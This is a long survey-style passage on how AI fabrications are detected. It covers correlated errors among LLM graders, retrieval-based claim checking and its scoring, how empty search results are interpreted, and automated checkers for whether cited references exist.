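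Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference to the number of effective votes. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate graders barely improved the majority vote.

People often disagree about how such sentences relate, so some of the graders' "errors" may be reasonable readings. This cannot explain the whole result, because the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Checking facts is a different task, and graders' errors may be more or less correlated there.

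In a similar study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had graders choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten graders, made up of five open models with two prompts each, and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Stronger graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The correlation between the strong models' errors and those of the smaller open models was only 0.07.

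This suggests adding a weaker model to a strong one, but the weaker model would also wrongly dispute many of the strong one's correct grades. Suppose the strong grader is wrong on 8% of items and the weaker one on 34%, close to this study's averages. By the false agreement formula, a weaker grader with a correlation of 0.07 would repeat about 45% of the strong one's errors, while a second strong grader with a correlation of 0.56 would repeat about 60%. But the weaker grader would wrongly contradict the strong one on about 30% of all items, compared with 3% for the second strong grader. A panel of all the strong and weak models was equivalent to more independent votes than the three leading models, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%).

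Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant when the test counted each vote separately but not when it counted each item once. Hossain and colleagues tried to account for the graders' shared errors with two ways of ranking majority decisions, but neither did better than a plain majority vote on eight sets of factual claims.

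### Whether the developer matters

These studies disagree about whether two models from the same developer or family share more errors than two unrelated ones. The table gives the figure for related models minus the figure for unrelated ones, so a positive number means related models share more errors.

| Study | Material | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Kim and colleagues | Hugging Face questions | Same wrong answer | +0.07 |
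| Kim and colleagues | HELM questions | Same wrong answer | +0.02 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims, averaging probe | Error correlation | +0.11 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims, logistic probe | Error correlation | +0.07 |
| Kohli | Pairs of sentences | Error correlation | +0.05 |
| Kohli | Choosing the better response | Error correlation | +0.11 |
| Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench, open models | Error correlation | −0.08 |
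| Hossain and colleagues | UltraFeedback, open models | Error correlation | +0.19 |
| Hossain and colleagues | RewardBench, leading models | Error correlation | −0.02 |

Some of these comparisons rest on very few models. Kohli had only two related pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading related models were all versions of Gemini. Their main open panel had only one model per family, so its "related" graders appear to be the same model with two prompts. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models, so their result deserves the most weight. They found a small increase after allowing for differences in accuracy.

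A shared developer probably increases the overlap slightly on average, but the particular pair and the strength of the models probably matter more. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate grader from each family lowered the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

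This is compatible with the larger benefit that Lu and colleagues found when the grader and generator came from different model families. Their graders read the generator's solutions, so similarities in how models from one family write and reason had more chance to sway them than in Gorbett and colleagues' study, where models judged claims from fixed datasets. Lu and colleagues also included mathematics and logic, where a second model helps more. The evidence against letting a model grade itself is stronger and more consistent than the evidence for any particular choice of developer.

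### Why two models rarely invent the same thing

Other studies suggest that fabrications are specific to one model. Tan and colleagues, for example, found a 9.6% overlap in self-consistent errors. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely reproduced parts of the invented references already circulating in the literature. When they fabricated a reference, they usually produced a new one.

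Agreement between models can be a sign that a reference is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that when three or more models independently gave the same reference, it matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, 5.8 times the rate for a single model.

These results are compatible with the high correlations among graders. Two models that each write a reference can choose from an enormous number of titles, so they seldom invent the same one. A grader that reads a finished reference can only accept or reject it, and it may find an invented title convincing even though it would never have written that title itself. Low overlap between the fabrications that models produce therefore does not imply a low rate of false agreement between graders.

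Errors also coincide more often when a multiple-choice question has fewer options. On HELM, two models that were both wrong had only three wrong answers to choose from, so some of their 60% agreement was due to chance. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% comes from questions without a short list of options and excludes errors that the second model made only sometimes.

Models are more likely to invent the same thing when the invention follows a common pattern. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined invented software components in code for the Rust programming language. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The study suggests that gaps in the models' training text confuse them in similar ways.

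Strong confidence does not rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. An exploratory comparison found that Claude models, which come from a different developer, shared some of these confident errors more often than chance would predict. The questions were multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to invented references.

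### Asking the second model for an answer

Models differ more in what they invent than in what they accept, so it should help to ask the second model for a detail before showing it the generator's version. For example, a developer can ask it who wrote a particular paper and compare the answer with the generator's reference. The second model may then produce a different answer instead of approving a plausible one. It may still repeat an obvious association, as GPT-4 did with invented titles built from real textbooks.

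The second model should have to list all of a reference's authors. In the biomedical study, models often gave the correct first author of a real paper and invented the co-authors, so a second model that supplied only the first author would appear to confirm such a reference. Failure to name the authors is only weak evidence of fabrication, because the second model may lack information about a real paper.

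Asking each model to list references on a subject is less useful for finding fabrications. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, most pairs of models had a Jaccard index between 0.15 and 0.25, meaning that only 15–25% of their combined references appeared in both lists. A checker that flagged every reference listed by only one model would therefore flag many real ones.

Before relying on a second model, a developer should test it on fabrications from the generator it will grade. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate error rates separately for each pair of grader and generator. In the earlier example, a test on general false claims would give a miss rate of 10%, while a test on false claims the generator accepts as true would give 28%.

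## Checking claims against retrieved sources

If neither the generator nor the grader learned a fact, asking a third model may not help. Retrieval-based checking instead searches for documents and gives them to the grader. Kumar and colleagues showed how much seeing the right source helps a grader, but outside a benchmark the checker has to find that source itself. The search may return a page about something similar, or nothing.

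Most checkers first split a text into atomic claims and reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. They then write search queries, fetch passages, decide whether the passages support the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. In a made-up example, a generator writes, "Ada Lindqvist, who won the Velden Prize in 1987, later taught hydrology in Oslo." Lindqvist is real and did teach in Oslo, but the generator invented the prize. The checker can miss the invented prize at any of these steps.

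### Splitting the text

The standard method of splitting text into claims comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the claims. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

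A careless split drops the fabricated detail. If the splitter keeps only the main clause, the grader receives "Ada Lindqvist taught hydrology in Oslo" and approves it. Limiting the number of claims has the same effect. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) extracted at most ten claims from each encyclopedia article they checked, so the rest of a long article went unexamined. *EAVer* (2026), which trains one model to do the whole job, measures these omissions by comparing the extracted claims with a reference list, and penalises them.

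The next step replaces words such as "she" or "the prize" with names, because nobody can search for "she won it in 1987". SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) does this and then discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the user's question. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the developers of a later checker, VeriScore, objected that this filter also removes many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewording step.

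Discarding irrelevant claims can hide details that depend on a fabrication. In the FActScore data, many irrelevant claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim, as a sentence about the Velden Prize jury would. Min and colleagues' annotators did not check these claims, but the claims still lowered the model's score.

### Writing queries and fetching passages

VeriScore uses the simplest search query, the claim itself, while SAFE has a language model write queries for Google. In both cases the query contains the invented name, and the search returns the closest matches, perhaps a biography of Lindqvist or a page about a different Velden award. A query such as "Velden Prize 1987 winner" also presupposes that the prize exists, so it would be better to check that first.

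Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject of each article, so the generator's claims could not influence which evidence they retrieved. But a page about Lindqvist may omit a real award that the awarding body lists on its own website.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter procedure in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. To check where a company's founder was born, for example, the system had to find the founder's name and a quotation confirming it before it could search for the birthplace. This should stop a chain of queries at the first invented fact. But with a small open model (Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters), accuracy was 14 to 23 percentage points lower than with a single search. Many runs failed because the model did not produce its intermediate answers in the required form, and the researchers counted those runs as errors.

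The same study shows how easily a grader mistakes a near match for a match. It included 65 claims that human annotators had labelled "not enough information" after consulting Wikipedia. The researchers first let the system search a small collection of passages, then all of Wikipedia.

| What the system could search | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---:|
| Small collection with nothing on the claim's subject | 1 of 39 |
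| Small collection with passages about a related claim | 15 of 26 |
| All of Wikipedia | 51 of 65 |

With all of Wikipedia available, 48 of the 51 errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", and the other three were technical failures. On claims that Wikipedia could settle, accuracy barely changed. The system therefore worked well when nothing relevant existed, but once a search returned a page on the right subject, the grader usually treated that page as settling the claim.

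This result is limited evidence about fabrications. Wikipedia may contain relevant passages that the annotators missed, so some of the 48 verdicts may be right. A verdict of "refuted" would also flag an invention, even if the grader's reason was poor. Still, a test that pairs unsupported claims with empty or unrelated evidence will make a checker look better than it is. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues more generally that how researchers build such items determines what a test can show about a checker.

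### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

A grader given a source passage may still fill gaps from memory. If the page about Lindqvist mentions "several awards", a grader that finds the Velden Prize plausible may count it among them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) guards against this with a separate model call that is given only the claim and the cited source text, and judges whether that text alone fully supports the claim.

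Some newer checkers deliberately rely on memory. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how a checker called FaStFact skips the search for claims that its model can judge with confidence. EAVer also uses confidence to choose between a direct verdict and a search. This saves money, but the grader never looks up the fabrications it confidently rates as true, which are the ones that most need a search.

Min and colleagues compared automatic and human verdicts on claims in machine-written biographies. Where two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the biographies. The researchers then replaced the human labels with those of a model that read retrieved Wikipedia passages. When ChatGPT did the grading, it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. It estimated that 65.1% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT were supported, while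 the human labels put the figure at 58.3%.

A smaller model, combined with a second test based on word probabilities, estimated 58.7%. The paper's headline error rate of under 2% is based on results like this, which compare average scores rather than verdicts on individual claims. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than this combination did, although its average was further off.

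### Adding up the score

For one answer, the FActScore is

supported claims ÷ all claims

and a model's score is the average over all the answers in which it did not decline to respond. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Equal weights make a single fabrication nearly invisible. If a biography contains 35 claims and only the Velden Prize is invented, it scores 97%.

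A model can also raise its FActScore by writing less. SAFE therefore comes with a measure called F1@K, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall based on the length that people prefer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the formulas for VeriScore's version:

P = S ÷ N  R = min(S ÷ K, 1)  F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here N is the number of claims, S is the number supported, and K is the number of correct claims expected from a good answer. These precision and recall values describe the answer, not how well the grader detects fabrications.

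This score can reward an answer that contains more fabrications. With K = 64, an answer with 36 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones scores 0.69, while one with 64 supported and 16 unsupported scores 0.89. That may be reasonable for comparing how informative models are, but the number of unsupported claims is a more direct measure for auditing fabrications.

### How well current checkers do

The early checkers do poorly on difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 621 claims from long research reports written by AI search agents. They planted 120 errors, including misattributed citations and invented references, and other errors occurred naturally. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, generates follow-up questions about details in each one, and searches again if the evidence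 is insufficient.

The paper's precision and recall for supported claims, together with the accuracy figures, imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. The miss and false alarm rates below are approximations derived from these figures. A miss is an unsupported claim that the checker accepted.

| Checker | Underlying model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
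| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 20% | 59% |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 23% | 63% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 41% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 78% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 20% | 8% |

SAFE and VeriScore read short search snippets and often default to "unsupported" when the search fails, so they catch most errors but also flag most sound claims. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, accepts a source as support if it is on roughly the right topic. It is the most accurate of the older systems, yet it passes more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval misses about as many unsupported claims as SAFE but flags far fewer sound ones. It costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

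The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised the benchmark's labels while reviewing that checker's verdicts. But the labels needed revising, since specialists with relevant publications, working alone, correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers knew. After three rounds of reviewing AI verdicts and evidence, accuracy was 90.9%. Human labels are therefore an unreliable standard for claims this difficult unless the labellers also see good evidence.

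More searching does not always improve accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with procedures that allowed follow-up questions or a choice of search tools. When evidence was easy to find, these procedures used roughly two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy. The conclusion held when they searched all of Wikipedia and when they tested the tool-using agent on 714 new claims.

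The results probably differ from DeepFact's because the claims differ. For 109 of 128 claims in Pavlíček and colleagues' study, one search of the whole of Wikipedia found all the necessary evidence, so further searches could add little. Evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a paper, and snippets miss it. The 9-billion-parameter model may also have been too weak to use the extra searches well.

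### Web-connected graders in system cards

AI developers use similar graders to produce the factuality figures in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported that, with browsing enabled, 4.5% of claims made by GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the earlier model o3. It also reported at least one major error in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's.

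OpenAI had people assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. Staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, given how poorly unaided experts did in the DeepFact study. But the disagreement rate of one claim in four is much higher than the error rate of one in 22, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many fabrications the grader accepted. The gap between the two models is easier to trust than either model's absolute figure, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

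The card also describes a test with public prompts. The grader, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark them true, false or unsure in batches of ten. GPT-5 with reasoning made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Because o3 was also grading its own answers, and models tend to rate their own output leniently, any self-preference would probably have narrowed that gap.

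The card's main text does not explain how "unsure" verdicts affect the error rate, although many fabrications may receive that label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing safety test results across cards, because graders, datasets and policies change over time. The same reasoning applies to factuality results.

### When the search finds nothing

A search for the invented Velden Prize finds nothing, but so does a search for a real regional prize that one local newspaper mentioned in 1987, so the grader can't tell from the results which prize is real. An empty result is stronger evidence of fabrication when the search covers more of the sources where a real prize would appear.

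Let b be the base rate of inventions, and c the share of real items that the search would find. If the search never finds an invention, then

chance of invention after an empty result = b ÷ (b + (1 − b)(1 − c))

An empty result from a nearly complete index of journal articles is strong evidence that an article is invented, while an empty web search for a minor local award is weak evidence that the award is. If 5% of items are invented and a search finds 99% of the real ones, there is an 84% chance that an item with no results is invented. If the search finds only half of the real ones, the chance is just under 10%, and treating empty results as proof would cause more than nine false alarms for every invention caught.

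Sources cover obscure subjects less well, which lowers c, but generators also invent more about them, which has the opposite effect on the calculation. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most common people to 16% for the rarest. An auditor who uses one average base rate will doubt obscure facts too readily in some texts and not readily enough in others.

Min and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia did not mention it. They examined 30 claims from the search engine PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven could be checked only by reading the whole page, often because a fact that should have been there was missing. One of these seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which may well be true. Another three of the 30 were annotation errors, typically because the fact was on a different page. For example, Wikipedia's article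 on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore does not mention the job.

A separate verdict for missing evidence avoids calling such facts false, but the error rate still depends on how that verdict is counted. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, a grader found 68.4% of the sampled claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to settle from the Wikipedia article. These verdicts give an error rate of nearly 32% if the unsettled claims count as errors, and less than 2% if they are left out.

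The "refuted" verdicts were also the least reliable. Saeed and Razniewski had a person check 33 verdicts of each kind. The person judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at least nine of the grader's 33 refutations were wrong by that standard. An invented subject would not appear in these figures because it has no Wikipedia page. It would also drop out of the separate web-based score if the search found no usable source.

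Several recent papers propose stricter rules for answering "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) has models answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact question, and "unknown" if the evidence is partial, or is complete only for another period or collection. For example, a full list of prize winners from 1990 onwards would not justify a "no" about a 1987 award. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a lookup that worked and found nothing from one that failed, for example because the database timed out, and from an out-of-date record. *GroundEval* (2026) gives an AI agent full credit for a correct "no" only if it searched the places where a record should have been.

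The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Example | What an empty result becomes | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or unsupported | Min and colleagues | Unsupported | False alarms on obscure facts |
| Leave unsettled claims out | Precision in Saeed and Razniewski | Nothing | Missed fabrications |
| Report unsettled claims separately | True, false and unverifiable rates in Saeed and Razniewski | Its own category | Depends on what the user does with it |
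| Fail the claim but mark the reason | *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* | Failed, with a note that evidence is missing | False alarms, which a reviewer can find |
| "No" only with complete evidence | *When Absence Is Evidence* | Usually "unknown" | Missed fabrications where sources are patchy |

An overly cautious grader may answer "not enough information" even when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten graders identical passages, and the graders withheld a verdict on between 8% and 38% of the claims that had a definite label. In four such cases in the main experiment, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fake news site, but the grader withheld a verdict because the evidence didn't address the events themselves.

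The researchers also tried rules that changed any poorly justified verdict to "not enough information". Across 293 claims, the rules undid ten correct verdicts and fixed five wrong ones. The most harmful rule required a second review whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. It wrongly flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" can be a verb.

For an audit of fabrications, the best default seems to be recording why each check found no match. The auditor can then flag empty results from nearly complete sources, send empty results from less complete sources to a person, and repeat failed lookups. These three groups need separate counts because a single error rate would hide how much of it comes from gaps in the sources.

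### When the record has gaps

A checker may also consult an official list, and graders tend to trust such lists even when entries are missing. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs often replace older ones. The researchers wrote 48 answers that cited a replaced RFC as if it were current and asked four graders to find the mistake. Each grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, with any explicit mention of the replacement removed from the abstracts.

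When the graders also received a correct record of replacements, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the entries, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". They varied how they presented this record and counted a catch only if the grader identified the document as replaced. The table gives the number of catches among those 24.

| Grader | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning about gaps |
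|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The drop was similar when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping half of the entries. For most of the missed errors, the graders made no comment, so a reader of the output would not have known that the record and the documents conflicted.

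"No replacement recorded" was true but hardly helped, because the graders treated a missing entry as a negative answer. This habit makes a bad citation look sound when the list contains replacements, and it would make a real item look invented if the list contained existing things, such as prizes or articles.

Warning the graders that the record was incomplete restored most of the detections that three of them had lost, although the change for Claude was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The warning also brought back false alarms. When the incomplete record was presented as fact, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, but it flagged eight with the warning, the same number as with no record. The graders seem to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

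The graders left some errors unreported because the answer format gave them no way to flag a conflict. In a follow-up test, the researchers added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other graders rarely or never did. The option is easy to add, and a developer can quickly test whether a particular grader uses it.

These errors were outdated citations, not fabrications, and the test covered one collection of documents. The graders also had both texts, which gave them evidence that the record might be wrong. A grader checking an invented prize usually has no second document for comparison.

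### When the search finds the invention

Checking claims against retrieved sources can fail when other people have copied a fabricated reference, because a search can then find it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay traced a reference to a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors were real people who had published on related topics.

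Google Scholar extracts references from the works it indexes and tries to match each one to a document. If it finds no match, it may create an entry marked "CITATION" from the reference alone. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented reference can get an entry in the same way, with a title, authors and a growing citation count. Library catalogues and reference managers can then spread the entry further.

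Language models may not have started this error. Some papers citing the reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Aarontay notes that these papers come from poor-quality sources and their dates may be wrong, but people have always copied references without reading them and mistakenly merged two real papers into one reference.

The case also shows how a web-connected grader can fail. aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited the same non-existent paper. The paid version, which reasoned for longer, sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the prompt.

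A checker that counts mentions would treat 43 citations as strong confirmation, although they may all repeat one mistake. It should require a primary source: the publisher's page or the full text for a paper, and the awarding organisation's list of winners for the Velden Prize. A citation, a biography or a catalogue entry built from a citation shows only that someone has repeated the claim.

Restricting the search to selected sources also helps keep out copied inventions. Saeed and Razniewski used 133 chosen websites for subjects outside Wikipedia, and blocked Wikipedia and its copies so that the second search would not repeat the first. According to aarontay, the scholarly indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create entries for unmatched references. They can still attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title if their matching is too loose. A smaller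 collection also includes fewer real but obscure items, so more searches return nothing.

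## Checking whether a cited work exists and supports the claim

An invented journal article is easier to catch than an invented prize, because databases such as CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar index a large share of published papers. An existence check compares a reference with these databases to see whether the cited work is real and its details are right. A support check involves reading the work to see whether it backs the claim. A false claim about a real paper, such as the earlier one about Zhao and colleagues, passes an existence check but fails a support check.

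### From a line of text to a verdict

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe CiteTracer, a checker that follows the usual stages. It first divides each reference into fields such as title, authors, venue, year and identifier. Software that reads text from a page image can misspell a name, and a reference may continue in the next column, so CiteTracer gives a language model both the image and the transcription and has it correct the text. An error at this stage can make a genuine reference look fabricated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that another checker gave different results from run to run because it used a language model to extract the fields.

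CiteTracer then looks for the work, starting with the sources that take the least effort to search. It checks its store of confirmed references, follows any link or DOI, queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as the evidence confirms the reference. The checker in *CiteAudit* also keeps a store, and immediately accepts a reference whose numerical representation is close enough to that of a stored reference. This saves time, but a reference with one altered title word could pass because its representation would be nearly the same.

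The next stage compares the reference with the record. A common measure for titles is

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer title)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, accept a reference if the similarity is above 0.9. Swapping "large" for "small" in a title of 60 characters takes five edits, which leaves a similarity of 0.92, so the altered title passes. *CiteAudit*'s checker is stricter and requires every content word of an academic title to match.

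Other citation fields need looser rules because genuine references vary. *CiteAudit*'s instructions allow initials, missing accents, "et al.", authors in a different order, and a gap of up to two years between a preprint and its published version. Another rule rejects a match if the only evidence is a different paper's bibliography, which protects against fabricated citations copied from other papers, like the one aarontay traced.

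A generator can attach a real link to an invented title, so a working link doesn't prove that the cited work exists. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) sends a reference to a second model for review when its link or identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title.

The last stage is the verdict. *CiteAudit*'s checker has only "real" and "fake", so a paper that it cannot find becomes a fake. CiteTracer adds a third verdict, "potential", which covers three situations:

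- an author's name appears as a nickname or in a different transliteration
- the source is not academic, such as a blog post or a code repository
- no public record gives a minor detail, such as the page numbers.

This verdict keeps many careless or unusual references from being classed as fabrications. But CiteTracer sends references for which it finds no evidence to the part of the system that decides whether a reference is fabricated, so a genuine paper that no database lists could still end up there.

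### What counts as an error

Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. The citation has the right authors and venue, but the real title is much longer and spells out both abbreviations. Xu and colleagues classify this as an "error citation", as distinct from a "ghost citation", which nobody can trace. The same reference is a fake under *CiteAudit*'s rules, a minor error under Khajavi and colleagues' definition, and a hallucinated title under CiteTracer's.

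The table compares how the four systems treat other references. CiteVerifier is the program that Xu and colleagues built.

| Reference | CiteAudit | CiteCheck | CiteTracer | CiteVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such work | Fake | Major error | Hallucinated | Invalid |
| Real work, one word changed in a long title | Fake | Minor error | Hallucinated | Usually valid |
| Real work, wrong authors | Fake | Minor error | Hallucinated | Valid |
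| Real work, wrong year | Fake, with an allowance for preprints | Minor error | Hallucinated | Valid |

CiteVerifier does not check authors or years because its developers wanted to find untraceable works, not every mistake. It would therefore accept a real title with an entirely invented author list. *CiteAudit* is inconsistent about missing authors. Its test set labels a reference with a missing author as fake, but its checker's instructions allow shortened author lists.

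Recall figures from these systems are therefore not comparable. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on references with 14 types of error and found that the definition of a fabricated reference affects which checker comes first. The ranking changed when they rescored the types in which a reference describes a real work inaccurately. They release separate labels for each type so a conference or journal can apply its own definition.

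### Constructed fakes and natural ones

*CiteAudit* has two test sets. The constructed set contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by changing the title, authors or other details of real references. The natural set contains 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly records. The table gives recall and the false alarm rate for six checkers, calculated from the published counts. GPTZero is a commercial service.

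| Checker | Constructed: recall | Constructed: false alarms | Natural: recall | Natural: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

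*CiteAudit*'s own checker is clearly the best on the natural set, although a quarter of its flags there were wrong (149 of 593). GPT-5.2 looks almost as good on the constructed set, but it flagged nearly half of the real references in the natural set.

The researchers argue that the constructed set is a faithful substitute for the natural one. Their statistical evidence is that GPTZero caught 72.4% of the fakes in both, but this compares only one checker on one measure. Between the two sets, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17.4% to 47.0%, and Llama's recall fell by more than half. Anyone who chose a grader from the constructed results would have picked GPT-5.2 over Gemini and had more than three times as many false alarms on natural references.

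The false alarm rates for Gemini, Llama and two other open models are also suspiciously close on the two sets, differing by less than 0.04 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of half a point or more. It is hard to see why four models would behave almost identically on both sets while GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to 1,379, so the counts need independent confirmation.

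The results may have been erratic partly because the models did not always search. When the researchers tried some of them through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably run a verifiable search, even when explicitly told to. The paper gives no counts for this. But if a grader sometimes searches and sometimes answers from memory, its average score is a poor measure of how well it performs with either method. A developer can avoid the problem by having a program run the search and pass the results to the model.

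### Lookups and false alarms

Some recent models are surprisingly good at spotting faulty references without looking them up. In Kim, Brendel and Reizinger's main test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.4 caught 76.7% and wrongly flagged 22.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% but wrongly flagged 70.2%. The test material probably helped, because nearly all the genuine references are papers from five major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which models are likely to have met often in training. Some of the errors, such as placeholder author names or a future publication date, can also be spotted without a lookup.

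Giving a model search tools raised recall but also false alarms. With access to CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 83.7% to 96.7% and its false alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference after one failed lookup, without trying the other databases. With a different tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rose from 91.6% to 99.0% and its false alarm rate from 16.1% to 43.1%. But the researchers ran the two Claude tests four months apart, and the model behind the service may have changed.

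Khajavi and colleagues report a large benefit from searching. They took 982 physics references, left 356 unchanged, and had a model add minor errors to some of the rest and turn the others into fictitious papers. They measured performance by F1, averaged equally over the three classes. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most with web search, from 55.1 to 78.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 12.5 points to reach 81.2, and GPT 5.4 gained 10.4 to reach 73.1. The two studies are compatible, because GPT-5.1's F1 also improved with lookups, and a combined score can rise even when more authors are falsely accused.

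Both studies got their best results when they used a program to look up papers. Khajavi and colleagues' system finds the closest real paper, then asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to compare it with the reference and score the match from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7.25 counts as exact and one below 1.25 as a major error. The system itself scored 88.7 on average and 98.3 on fictitious papers, but only 81.7 on minor errors, which are easy to confuse with acceptable variation.

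Kim, Brendel and Reizinger used a rule-based program to settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this combination caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this performance as an upper bound.

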